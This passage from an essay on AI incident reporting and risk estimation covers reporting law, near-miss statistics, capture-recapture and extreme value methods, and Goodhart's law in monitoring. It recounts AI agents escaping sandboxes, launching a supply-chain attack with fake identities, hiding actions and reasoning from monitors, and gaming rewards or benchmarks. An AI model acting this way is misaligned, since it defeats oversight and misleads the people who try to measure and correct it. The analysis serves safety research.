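A safe harbour might protect a negligent company from the people it harmed. The aviation rules reduce this danger by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. An AI version could reduce it further by protecting only the report, so that victims could still use server logs and other evidence. A safe harbour would be easiest to justify for near misses, which have few or no victims to compensate.

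Even good protection does not guarantee that companies will take part. The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its reporting system on the aviation one and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think participation could also be low in AI, because developers compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unionised staff. There are also so few leading developers that if one refused to take part, a large share of events could go unreported. This is a good argument for requiring developers to report the most serious near misses.

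### Report overload

If the law required a report on every near miss, the recipient might not be able to read them all. OpenAI and Anthropic are already investigating tens of thousands of events. A state office that received 30,000 reports a year would need about 35 full-time analysts to read them if each report took two hours. NASA's aviation programme receives far more reports than that, but its staff have at times fully processed only a fifth of them.

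Rules could require individual reports only for a short list of events, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, taking administrator control of a shared service or altering its own logs. For other events, developers could submit quarterly totals, along with the number of agent runs. The EU code already accepts aggregate data on near misses when a company reports a related serious incident.

The list of reportable incidents has to be precise. Wei and Heim describe how unclear rules on safety defects let car manufacturers deny that problems were safety-related, including one problem that later led to a recall. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The phrase "materially increased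 catastrophic risk" in SB 53's deception clause leaves similar room for argument.

Duplicate rules can also overload the companies. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single AI incident could already call for reports to California, the EU and a White House process, and from January it could also call for one to New York. The rules that accept compliance with federal standards could reduce this burden, if those standards are strict enough.

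### Trade secrets and shared lessons

Extending the rules explicitly to training and evaluation would expose more sensitive information, since a report might reveal an unreleased model or a training method. SB 53 deals with this mostly through confidentiality. Only officials with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use, and California's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, must be anonymised and omit trade secrets. New York's annual summaries begin in 2028.

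Such summaries are safe to publish but may not teach other developers much. A warning that isolated agents had used a software download service to exchange messages and reach the internet would prompt developers to check their own services, whereas a report of three critical incidents during training would not. The warning would also reveal little about how OpenAI trains its models. Reporting rules could therefore require a short public account of the failed barrier and keep the rest confidential. If other companies use the same software, publication may have to wait until they can repair it.

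Sharing among competitors also raises antitrust questions, which Wei and Heim advise policymakers to settle in advance. An authority could avoid some of these questions by collecting the reports and sending out the warnings itself, as NASA does in aviation.

### Evidence and investigation

Fear of litigation can lead companies to keep fewer records, so GovAI's fifth recommendation specifies the data that developers must preserve. act legal also notes that signs of an approaching incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time the company learns of it. The EU code requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that helps only if the original logs still exist when the investigation starts. Preserving every transcript would be expensive and could expose users' private data, so the rule might require developers to keep full logs for a few weeks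 and anything a monitor flagged for longer.

Incidents would be easier to attribute if agents identified themselves to the websites they visited, because a victim could then contact the developer at once. But an agent that is breaking its limits might remove the identifier, and someone running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could switch the identifier off. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, also argue that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Logs that the agent cannot alter are therefore better evidence than its own account.

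The state laws place the duty to report on whoever trained the model. A bank that runs an agent on another company's model doesn't have to report under these laws, and the developer of an open-weight model may never see what happens on someone else's computer. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on autonomy, tools and where the system is used instead of on computing power, and would collect reports from the whole supply chain. Pesticide reporting in the United States already works roughly this way, drawing on farm workers, doctors, poison centres and state governments. Collecting reports from more sources covers more of the harm, but it also produces more duplicates and more reports to sort.

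Independent investigators could examine evidence that companies overlook or prefer not to publish. The EU rules do not require independent investigations. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was voluntary and did not cover the earlier events in training. The National Transportation Safety Board is a possible model. It cannot regulate, but companies cooperate with it, partly because participants get access to information about the accident.

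The EU code accepts a short first report, then requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule largely addresses the objection developers may raise that a good investigation takes longer than any reporting deadline allows, as well as the Frontier Model Forum's warning against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

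GovAI's final recommendation is for an outside body to follow up on repairs. A regulator that asked only for a plan might have accepted OpenAI's repair of Artifactory in July 2026. If it had also checked the results, it could have found that agents tried to get out through the rebuilt service on 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

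## Estimating accident rates from AI near misses

Even if companies reported every near miss, someone would still have to estimate how likely a serious accident is. The largest count published so far is the tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating, and it doesn't help much with that estimate. Mills (2026) first reported the count in the Axios article *Scoop* on 26 September. Her unnamed sources described models escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, creating message boards and trying to avoid monitors.

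The count combines events from tests and real use, and it includes both successful and failed attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the model misbehave. Outsiders can't check how serious a typical event is because, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI had publicly described only six cases in its announcement ten days earlier.

The count also lacks a measure of exposure. Mills reports that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If the 30,000 incidents came from 300,000 runs, agents misbehaved in one run in ten, but if they came from 30 million runs, including customers' ordinary work, the rate was one in a thousand. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is more useful because it is a rate. The model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs, and Anthropic explained that these were adversarial experiments in which the model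 could not finish the task without escaping.

To turn a count into an expected number of accidents, an analyst also needs the detection rate and the conditional accident probability, which the NRC estimates for each nuclear precursor:

expected accidents = (recorded incidents ÷ detection rate) × conditional accident probability.

Suppose reviewers recorded 30,000 incidents. If those were all the incidents, and one in a million leads to a serious accident, the expected number of serious accidents is 0.03. If they were only a tenth of the incidents, and one in a thousand leads to a serious accident, the expected number is 300. People would have noticed 300 serious accidents, so the second set of assumptions is too pessimistic. But an expected number of one or two would still be compatible with seeing none.

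### The 122 runs

The July test in which Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack provides better data on exposure. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all in 10 of those runs. Those 10 runs are 8.2 per cent of the total, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14 per cent if the runs were independent.

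The average doesn't show the large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in the remaining nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14% |

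The 8.2 per cent figure therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3.4 per cent.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI states that the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity and were not separate incidents. If only four of the ten runs (an invented number) would have gone wrong without an earlier agent's help, the rate for isolated agents would be 3.3 per cent, with an interval of 1.3 to 8.1 per cent.

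None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, given the agents open internet access and asked them to break into a simulated network. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Applying the 8.2 per cent rate to a billion ordinary runs a year would give 82 million such cases, which is implausible for agents that mostly do office work and programming.

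AISI acknowledges that it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It could learn more by repeating the test with the filters on, then with a correct prompt, then with internet access limited to the tools the task needs. Changing one condition at a time would show which matters most, although the task would still be a hacking challenge.

The chance that one of these actions leads to serious harm is even less certain. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19. The reasoning behind the 3/n bound would put the chance of harm below about 15 per cent per action, but this loose bound is unreliable because the actions were neither independent nor equally dangerous.

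In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. One refusal is very weak evidence of how reliable human review is, because a maintainer who approved 95 per cent of such requests would still refuse one in twenty. If the code had been approved, the harm would have depended on how many people used the software and how quickly someone noticed the code. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

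### Estimating what nobody found

AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI might have taken longer to notice an agent that used an ordinary connection, and it is now checking past tests for similar behaviour that it missed.

One way to estimate the number of missed events is to have two teams search the same runs independently. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the first team finds 40 events, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40 events, or 30 per cent. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 events are 30 per cent of the total:

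total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two teams have found 58 different events between them, so about 42 of an estimated 100 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the teams found so few of the same events, and the 95 per cent interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

The estimate is too low when both teams tend to miss the same kind of event. Suppose there are 200 events, 40 of them blatant and 160 subtle, and each team finds 80 per cent of the blatant ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Each team then finds 48 events on average, and about 27 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 85, less than half the true number, because the large overlap among blatant events makes both teams look thorough. If some events leave no trace in the transcripts, two teams that read only transcripts will never find them, even if their lists agree closely.

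The estimate can also be too high. If the teams describe the same event differently and recognise only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 150. The teams therefore have to agree beforehand on what counts as one event, which is difficult when a single agent's activity can count as one incident or 17.

AISI searched its runs with both automated scanning and expert readers. It could have made this kind of estimate if it had kept a separate list from each and the experts had not started from the scanner's results. Two reviews that use different evidence, such as transcripts and network logs, are less likely to miss the same events. A company could also plant known events in the records and count how many its reviewers find. This measures the detection rate directly, but only for the kinds of event that someone thought to plant, and the result goes out of date if training changes how visible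 the misbehaviour is.

### Predicting crashes from near-collisions

Even a complete list of events would not give the accident rate if none of them was an accident. Road-safety researchers have the same problem at junctions with few crashes. They apply extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the most extreme observations in a sample to estimate the chance of something more extreme than any of them.

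At a junction, researchers measure how close pairs of vehicles came to colliding, usually in seconds. A value of zero means a crash. They keep the near-collisions below a threshold of d seconds and fit a curve to how quickly these become rarer towards zero. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use a standard version in which the chance that an event below the threshold is a crash equals

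(1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ describes the spread of the values below the threshold, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. The predicted number of crashes a year is this chance multiplied by the yearly number of near-collisions below the threshold. The calculation requires no crash records.

The estimated crash probability is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose the threshold is 1 second and σ is 0.2 seconds. If ξ is 0.1, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 58 that a near-collision is a crash. The probability falls to 1 in 1,024 if ξ is −0.1, and to zero if ξ is −0.2. Researchers need a lot of observations because they have to estimate ξ from the few closest calls in their data.

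Songchitruksa and Tarko tested extreme value theory on right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights (*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, 2006). They filmed the traffic for eight hours and measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. They took the measurements frame by frame because neither of the two automatic video systems they tried was accurate enough (Songchitruksa and Tarko, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*).

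They then compared their predictions with historical crash records. At seven of the 12 junctions, the prediction fell within the confidence interval for the true crash rate. Perfect predictions would fall within a 95 per cent interval at about 11 of the 12, so the predictions were promising but far from accurate. The main problem was the short observation period. A simulation by Songchitruksa and Tarko suggested that three to six weeks of filming would give estimates about as precise as those from four years of crash records.

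Liu and colleagues tested whether near-collisions in a computer simulation could replace filming. They simulated the morning rush hour at five junctions in Leeds with two programs. One used simple driving rules to control the vehicles, and the other used a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They compared the predictions with crashes police recorded from 2021 to 2023. Near-collisions from the machine-learning model gave predictions in line with the real crash rates, but those from the rule-based program gave no meaningful predictions. Crashes in the machine-learning simulation were also a poor guide to real crashes, probably because the model's training data contained so few crashes.

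Near misses in a simulation can predict real accidents if the simulation reproduces how near misses arise. AI developers would have to show that this holds for their own sandboxes, but they don't have a record of real accidents to compare with.

Extreme value theory also assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate from observed levels to unobserved ones, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes. This is plausible for two cars because a one-second gap between them can shrink gradually to zero. But an AI agent working on a programming task and one attacking a stranger's server do not obviously lie on the same scale. Before applying the theory to AI, researchers would have to find a quantity that changes gradually as the danger grows.

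### Forecasting rare outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour, which it calls the elicitation probability. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that it usually refuses may still produce dangerous instructions once in a million attempts. A test that records only one answer per query will usually show a refusal, whether the chance of dangerous instructions is one in a million or one in a hundred.

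Developers test a model on perhaps a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. The more queries there are, the more likely it is that some of them have an unusually high elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. For the most dangerous queries, extreme value theory suggests that the score and the logarithm of its rarity lie roughly on a straight line. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ, then

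log(1/n) = aψ + b.

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will keep doing so:

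| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

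However, some forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so such a miss might mean forecasting one in a trillion when the true probability was one in a billion, which would matter much less to a developer than the same error near one in a thousand.

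Another experiment tested behaviour closer to a control incident. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 0.14 in cases where that probability had stayed below 0.5 throughout the test, which is when a forecast is most needed. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

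In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, because this took little computation. That probability leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a less compute-intensive way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from the unsafe version and reduce the weight of each answer according to how much less likely the original model is to give it.

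Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original would probably give none, while the unsafe version would give about 50. If the original is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to give each of those answers, its estimated rate of harmful answers is 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In the researchers' tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

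Angell and colleagues also found that testing one answer per query can miss most of the queries that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once. When it answered each query 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

The most serious problem for forecasting is how much a query's wording affects the answer. In one case, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million attempts, but 19 per cent of the time after the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. But attackers look for wordings that work, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so a forecast can be correct for the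 test queries and much too low for the public's queries.

Both methods also cover only single outputs. Angell and colleagues did not study models that reason before answering, or exchanges of more than one turn. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and each step depends on what it found in earlier ones. The probability of a bad answer also doesn't account for the chance that a sandbox, a monitor or a software maintainer stops it from causing harm.

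### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers account for later barriers using event trees, part of a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI. Assessors trace possible paths from a model's capabilities to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. Broad bands are sensible when data are scarce. But assessors have to judge many of the likelihoods themselves, so the result is more like a structured expert opinion than the NRC's calculations from pump and valve records.

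The supply-chain attack in AISI's test shows how little data there is for estimating accident rates. The path to a serious accident has at least four steps: an agent proposes malicious code, a maintainer approves it, people install it before anyone notices, and it does serious damage. AISI's runs give a rough rate for the first step under unusual conditions. The incident provides only one refusal as data on the second step and nothing on the last two. An analyst could borrow figures from supply-chain attacks by human hackers, but would have to justify assuming that AI agents are equally likely to succeed.

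An event tree also can include only accident paths that analysts have identified. AISI had given agents internet access to download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to approach real people. AI executives told Mills that models often get past safeguards with techniques that may never have occurred to a human. Developers can add each new path to the tree after an incident, as nuclear analysts do, but an AI model, unlike a reactor, can search for paths that the analysts left out.

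Analysts would also have to allow for barriers that fail together, as the pumps at Kewaunee did. AISI had deliberately removed two barriers at once by opening the internet connection and switching off the filters, and it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

Finally, failure rates have to be stable enough to measure. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models became more capable. In its later simulated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also had very different attack rates, so an average over both would not be accurate for either model.

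AI developers have one advantage over nuclear engineers, because they can repeat many tests at little expense. A developer could run 3,000 known escape attempts against the monitor before each release and, if the monitor caught them all, conclude that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 attempts of that kind. Testing each barrier this way, and several barriers at once, would give current failure rates and show some of the ways the barriers' failures depend on each other. The developer would still have no failure rate for attempts unlike those tested, which new models may well produce.

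## What happens when an indicator becomes a target

A developer can measure how often its monitor misses known kinds of escape attempt. If it then retrains the model to make fewer attempts, that miss rate may no longer apply, because the remaining attempts may look different. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, held workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. Participants named the law as a major difficulty, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

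Pressure to lower the number of recorded events can reduce either the number that occur or the share that is detected and reported. That share can fall even if no model is scheming, because staff can stop looking for events or reporting them, and training that penalises detected misbehaviour can leave undetected misbehaviour in place.

### Managing the count

Suppose a factory averages two injuries a quarter and pays everyone a bonus for any quarter with no recorded injuries. If injuries happen independently, workers who report every injury have a 14 per cent chance of the bonus. Halving the number of injuries, which might take new machinery, would raise the chance to 37 per cent. Reporting only one injury in five would instead raise it to 67 per cent without any spending.

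The evidence that people respond this way is suggestive. At Texas City, staff were afraid to report incidents and fell behind on process-safety tasks that no longer counted towards their bonus. Most physicians in the health-care survey said legal protection would make them report more. None of this shows how many reports are missing. Measuring that would require comparing the official count with a second source, such as clinic records.

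An AI company that publishes its own incident rate has similar incentives and more freedom, because it also decides what counts as an incident and how hard to search. Suppose two developers' agents each cause 1,000 incidents in a million runs. The first developer detects 80 per cent of them and reports 800, while the second detects 20 per cent and reports 200. A customer comparing the figures would choose the second developer, and the first could lower its published rate by cutting its monitoring budget. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and one asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring.

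Companies do have reasons to be candid. Their engineers need accurate figures, and concealing an incident risks a worse scandal later. Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip even though the police had never noticed it. But disclosing individual incidents is different from publishing a rate that competitors can use in their marketing.

Outside reviewers can check the detection rate. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If agents had used it, OpenAI would have unintentionally undercounted incidents. OpenAI said it had repaired its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. They also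 gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from their public summary, and could not independently disclose anything it removed.

OpenAI agreed better terms with Apollo Research in November. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not of findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. To check an incident rate, reviewers would most need a random sample of the runs that the company's monitor did not flag.

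### Training against visible bad intentions

Training can lower a detection rate even if nobody is trying to make the rate look better. Suppose a model earns one point when its program passes a set of tests and loses one when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of doing the task.

| | Passes the tests | Flagged by the monitor | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
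|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheating, with the plan written out | 90% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cheating, with no written plan | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Without the penalty, training favours cheating over honest work, whether or not the model writes out its plan. With the penalty, cheating with a written plan gets less reward than honest work, but cheating without one still gets more than twice as much. The model can therefore end up cheating as often as before while the monitor flags far fewer runs. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common whatever the reason for the score.

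OpenAI found in research published in 2025 that models could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving when training directly penalised "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A developer that watched only the chain of thought would have mistaken this for an improvement.

The experiment shows that a penalty can cause concealment, but not that it always will. In the table, the model cheats equally well with or without a written plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that this should not hold for hard enough tasks, because a model needs the written text as working memory. If cheating without a written plan passed the tests only 35 per cent of the time, it would earn 0.25, less than honest work. But the paper also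 warns that the text might contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning at all.

They describe several ways in which training can affect the chain of thought without scoring it directly:

- The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good can also make the reasoning look good.
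- People who rate answers may see the reasoning and prefer answers whose reasoning looks harmless. Training then passes their preference on to the model.
- Developers use the monitor to find flaws in training tasks and fix them. Over several training runs, this may favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

The last of these is hard to avoid. Suppose a set of training tasks has ten exploitable flaws, and a model mentions eight of them in its reasoning and exploits the other two without comment. The developer fixes the eight, and the next model's count drops to zero. That makes it look as if all ten flaws are gone, but the next model can still learn to cheat from the two that remain.

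Korbak, Carroll and Baker, three OpenAI researchers, say the company has a standing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. In practice, the programs that grade a model's work during training should not see its reasoning. Such a rule has proved hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI later found that graders had seen chains of thought in parts of its own training. It concluded that this probably had little effect on how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, although a small change in something that models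 rarely mention would be hard to detect.

Researchers are looking for early signs of such changes. Korbak, Carroll and Baker test how well a model can control its chain of thought, because a model that gets better at this could also get better at hiding its reasoning. They find that this ability is unlikely to be a major risk at present, but warn that direct training pressure could make reasoning less informative even if the ability stays low. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (how easily a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning appears in the text). Both measures are useful only if developers don't train models to score well on them, because a model could learn to write a clear and complete explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

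### From 100 events to 20

Suppose a monitor reads a model's chains of thought and records 100 cases of cheating in 10,000 runs. The developer retrains the model and repeats the 10,000 runs on the same tasks, and the monitor records 20 cases. Either the model cheats less, the monitor detects a smaller share of the cheating, or both.

| | True events | Detection rate | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
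| Before retraining | 125 | 80% | 100 |
| Afterwards, if the model improved | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Afterwards, if its cheating became harder to detect | 125 | 16% | 20 |
| Afterwards, if both happened | 50 | 40% | 20 |

The developer might try to settle the question by running the monitor on old transcripts. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack is based on a similar replay, in which the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Replaying old transcripts is a sensible way to test whether a monitor recognises a known kind of event. But the developer's monitor in this example would still find 80 per cent of the old cases even if the retrained model had stopped writing down its plans, because the old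 transcripts still contain them. The developer needs to know how many of the new model's cases the monitor finds.

One way to tell whether the model has improved or the monitor has become less effective is to include tasks that a program can pass only by cheating, so that every pass shows cheating whatever the chain of thought contains. If passes on these tasks fall by about 80 per cent, the model has probably improved, at least on tasks like these. If they stay level, the monitor has probably become less effective.

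Another way is to have experts examine the actions in a random sample of the 9,980 runs that the monitor did not flag. These runs contain 105 missed cases if the cheating has become harder to detect, but only five if the model has improved. Under the first explanation, a sample of 500 would contain about five missed cases on average, and the chance of it containing none is about 0.5 per cent. Under the second, that chance is about 77 per cent. So 500 careful reviews would be nearly enough to settle which explanation is right, provided that the experts can recognise cheating without a written plan to guide them.

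The developer could also run a second monitor that reads only actions and network logs and whose results have never influenced training. If both monitors' counts fall by similar proportions, real improvement is the more likely explanation. If only the chain-of-thought monitor's count falls, concealment is more likely.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an experiment in which the company trained its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. If o3's true rate had stayed at 13 per cent, the tests would have to be missing 97 per cent of covert actions to produce the new figure, so at least some of the improvement is probably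 real. However, OpenAI warns that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models may have become better at recognising tests, in which case they might behave differently elsewhere.

### When the repair is real

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can fix a fault and not just hide it. Two of its three authors work with Anthropic. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents acted as automated researchers and devised ways to retrain small open-weight models. The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, usually one at a time.

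For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the retrained model had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They then combined the shares using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. This makes it hard to get a good result by improving on only some of the benchmarks. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks and 1 per cent on a fourth, the ordinary average is 60 per cent, but the geometric mean is 27 per cent. If it closes none of the gap on the fourth, the geometric mean is zero.

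The researchers also kept one benchmark for each fault secret from the agents. For all ten faults, the method that did best on the known benchmarks also improved on the original model's score on the secret one. The improvement persisted when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When they gave the agents only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This fits Goodhart's law, since raising one score without fixing the underlying fault is easier than raising several different ones.

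Another test used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour. The retrained models did better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. In the main experiments, the agents did not train against Petri, and the researchers did not use it to choose the winning methods. The secret benchmark is slightly weaker evidence, because the researchers used it to choose among the leading methods before running the Petri tests.

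These tests all measure the fault the agents were trying to fix. In the main experiments, the researchers guarded against other harm by rejecting any method that significantly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But fixing one alignment fault can worsen another, so in a later experiment the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 reduce all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise tests.

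After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. But Petri was also the target this time, so the result is weaker evidence of a real fix than the Petri results in the main experiments. It also doesn't cover faults beyond the ten measured. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that they did not test whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer would want to know whether the agent has other faults and whether the improvements last before treating a lower count as evidence of a safer agent.

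Some of the automated researchers also cheated to raise the score they were meant to improve. The monitors flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the flagged methods was among the researchers' reported winners. But the 2.4 per cent covers only detected cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

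The study shows that agents can score lower for misbehaviour without becoming better at concealing it. Its main results are convincing because the agents had to improve on several measures of behaviour at once, and because the researchers checked the results with measures the agents had not trained against.

### Keeping some indicators in reserve

A developer can therefore use some indicators to train models or reward staff and keep others in reserve. The chains of thought covered by OpenAI's commitment and the secret benchmarks are examples of reserved indicators. The drawback is that the developer can't directly use the faults it finds this way as training signals. In the worked example, the monitor found 100 written plans to cheat. Those transcripts show exactly where the model's reasoning went wrong, but penalising the plans could teach the model to stop writing them down.

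Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some ways of training a model's reasoning could make its behaviour substantially safer, so developers who avoid such training may give up a large benefit. They recommend that developers weigh such gains against the loss of a readable chain of thought, and think that a dramatic improvement in alignment might justify a small loss. A more ordinary drawback of avoiding this training is that the reasoning may be unfit to show to users unfiltered. When OpenAI left the reasoning of its gpt-oss models free of direct training pressure, it had to warn other developers to filter that reasoning before showing it to users, because it could contain false statements or language that broke OpenAI's safety policies.

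A developer can still act on what a reserved indicator reveals. If the monitor finds a model planning to rewrite the tests, engineers can block edits to the test files so that this form of cheating no longer earns a reward. Fixing flaws one by one still puts some pressure on what the monitor detects, as the example with ten flaws showed. But this pressure is much weaker than that from a penalty on every flagged run, and leaving the flaw in place would keep teaching the model to cheat.

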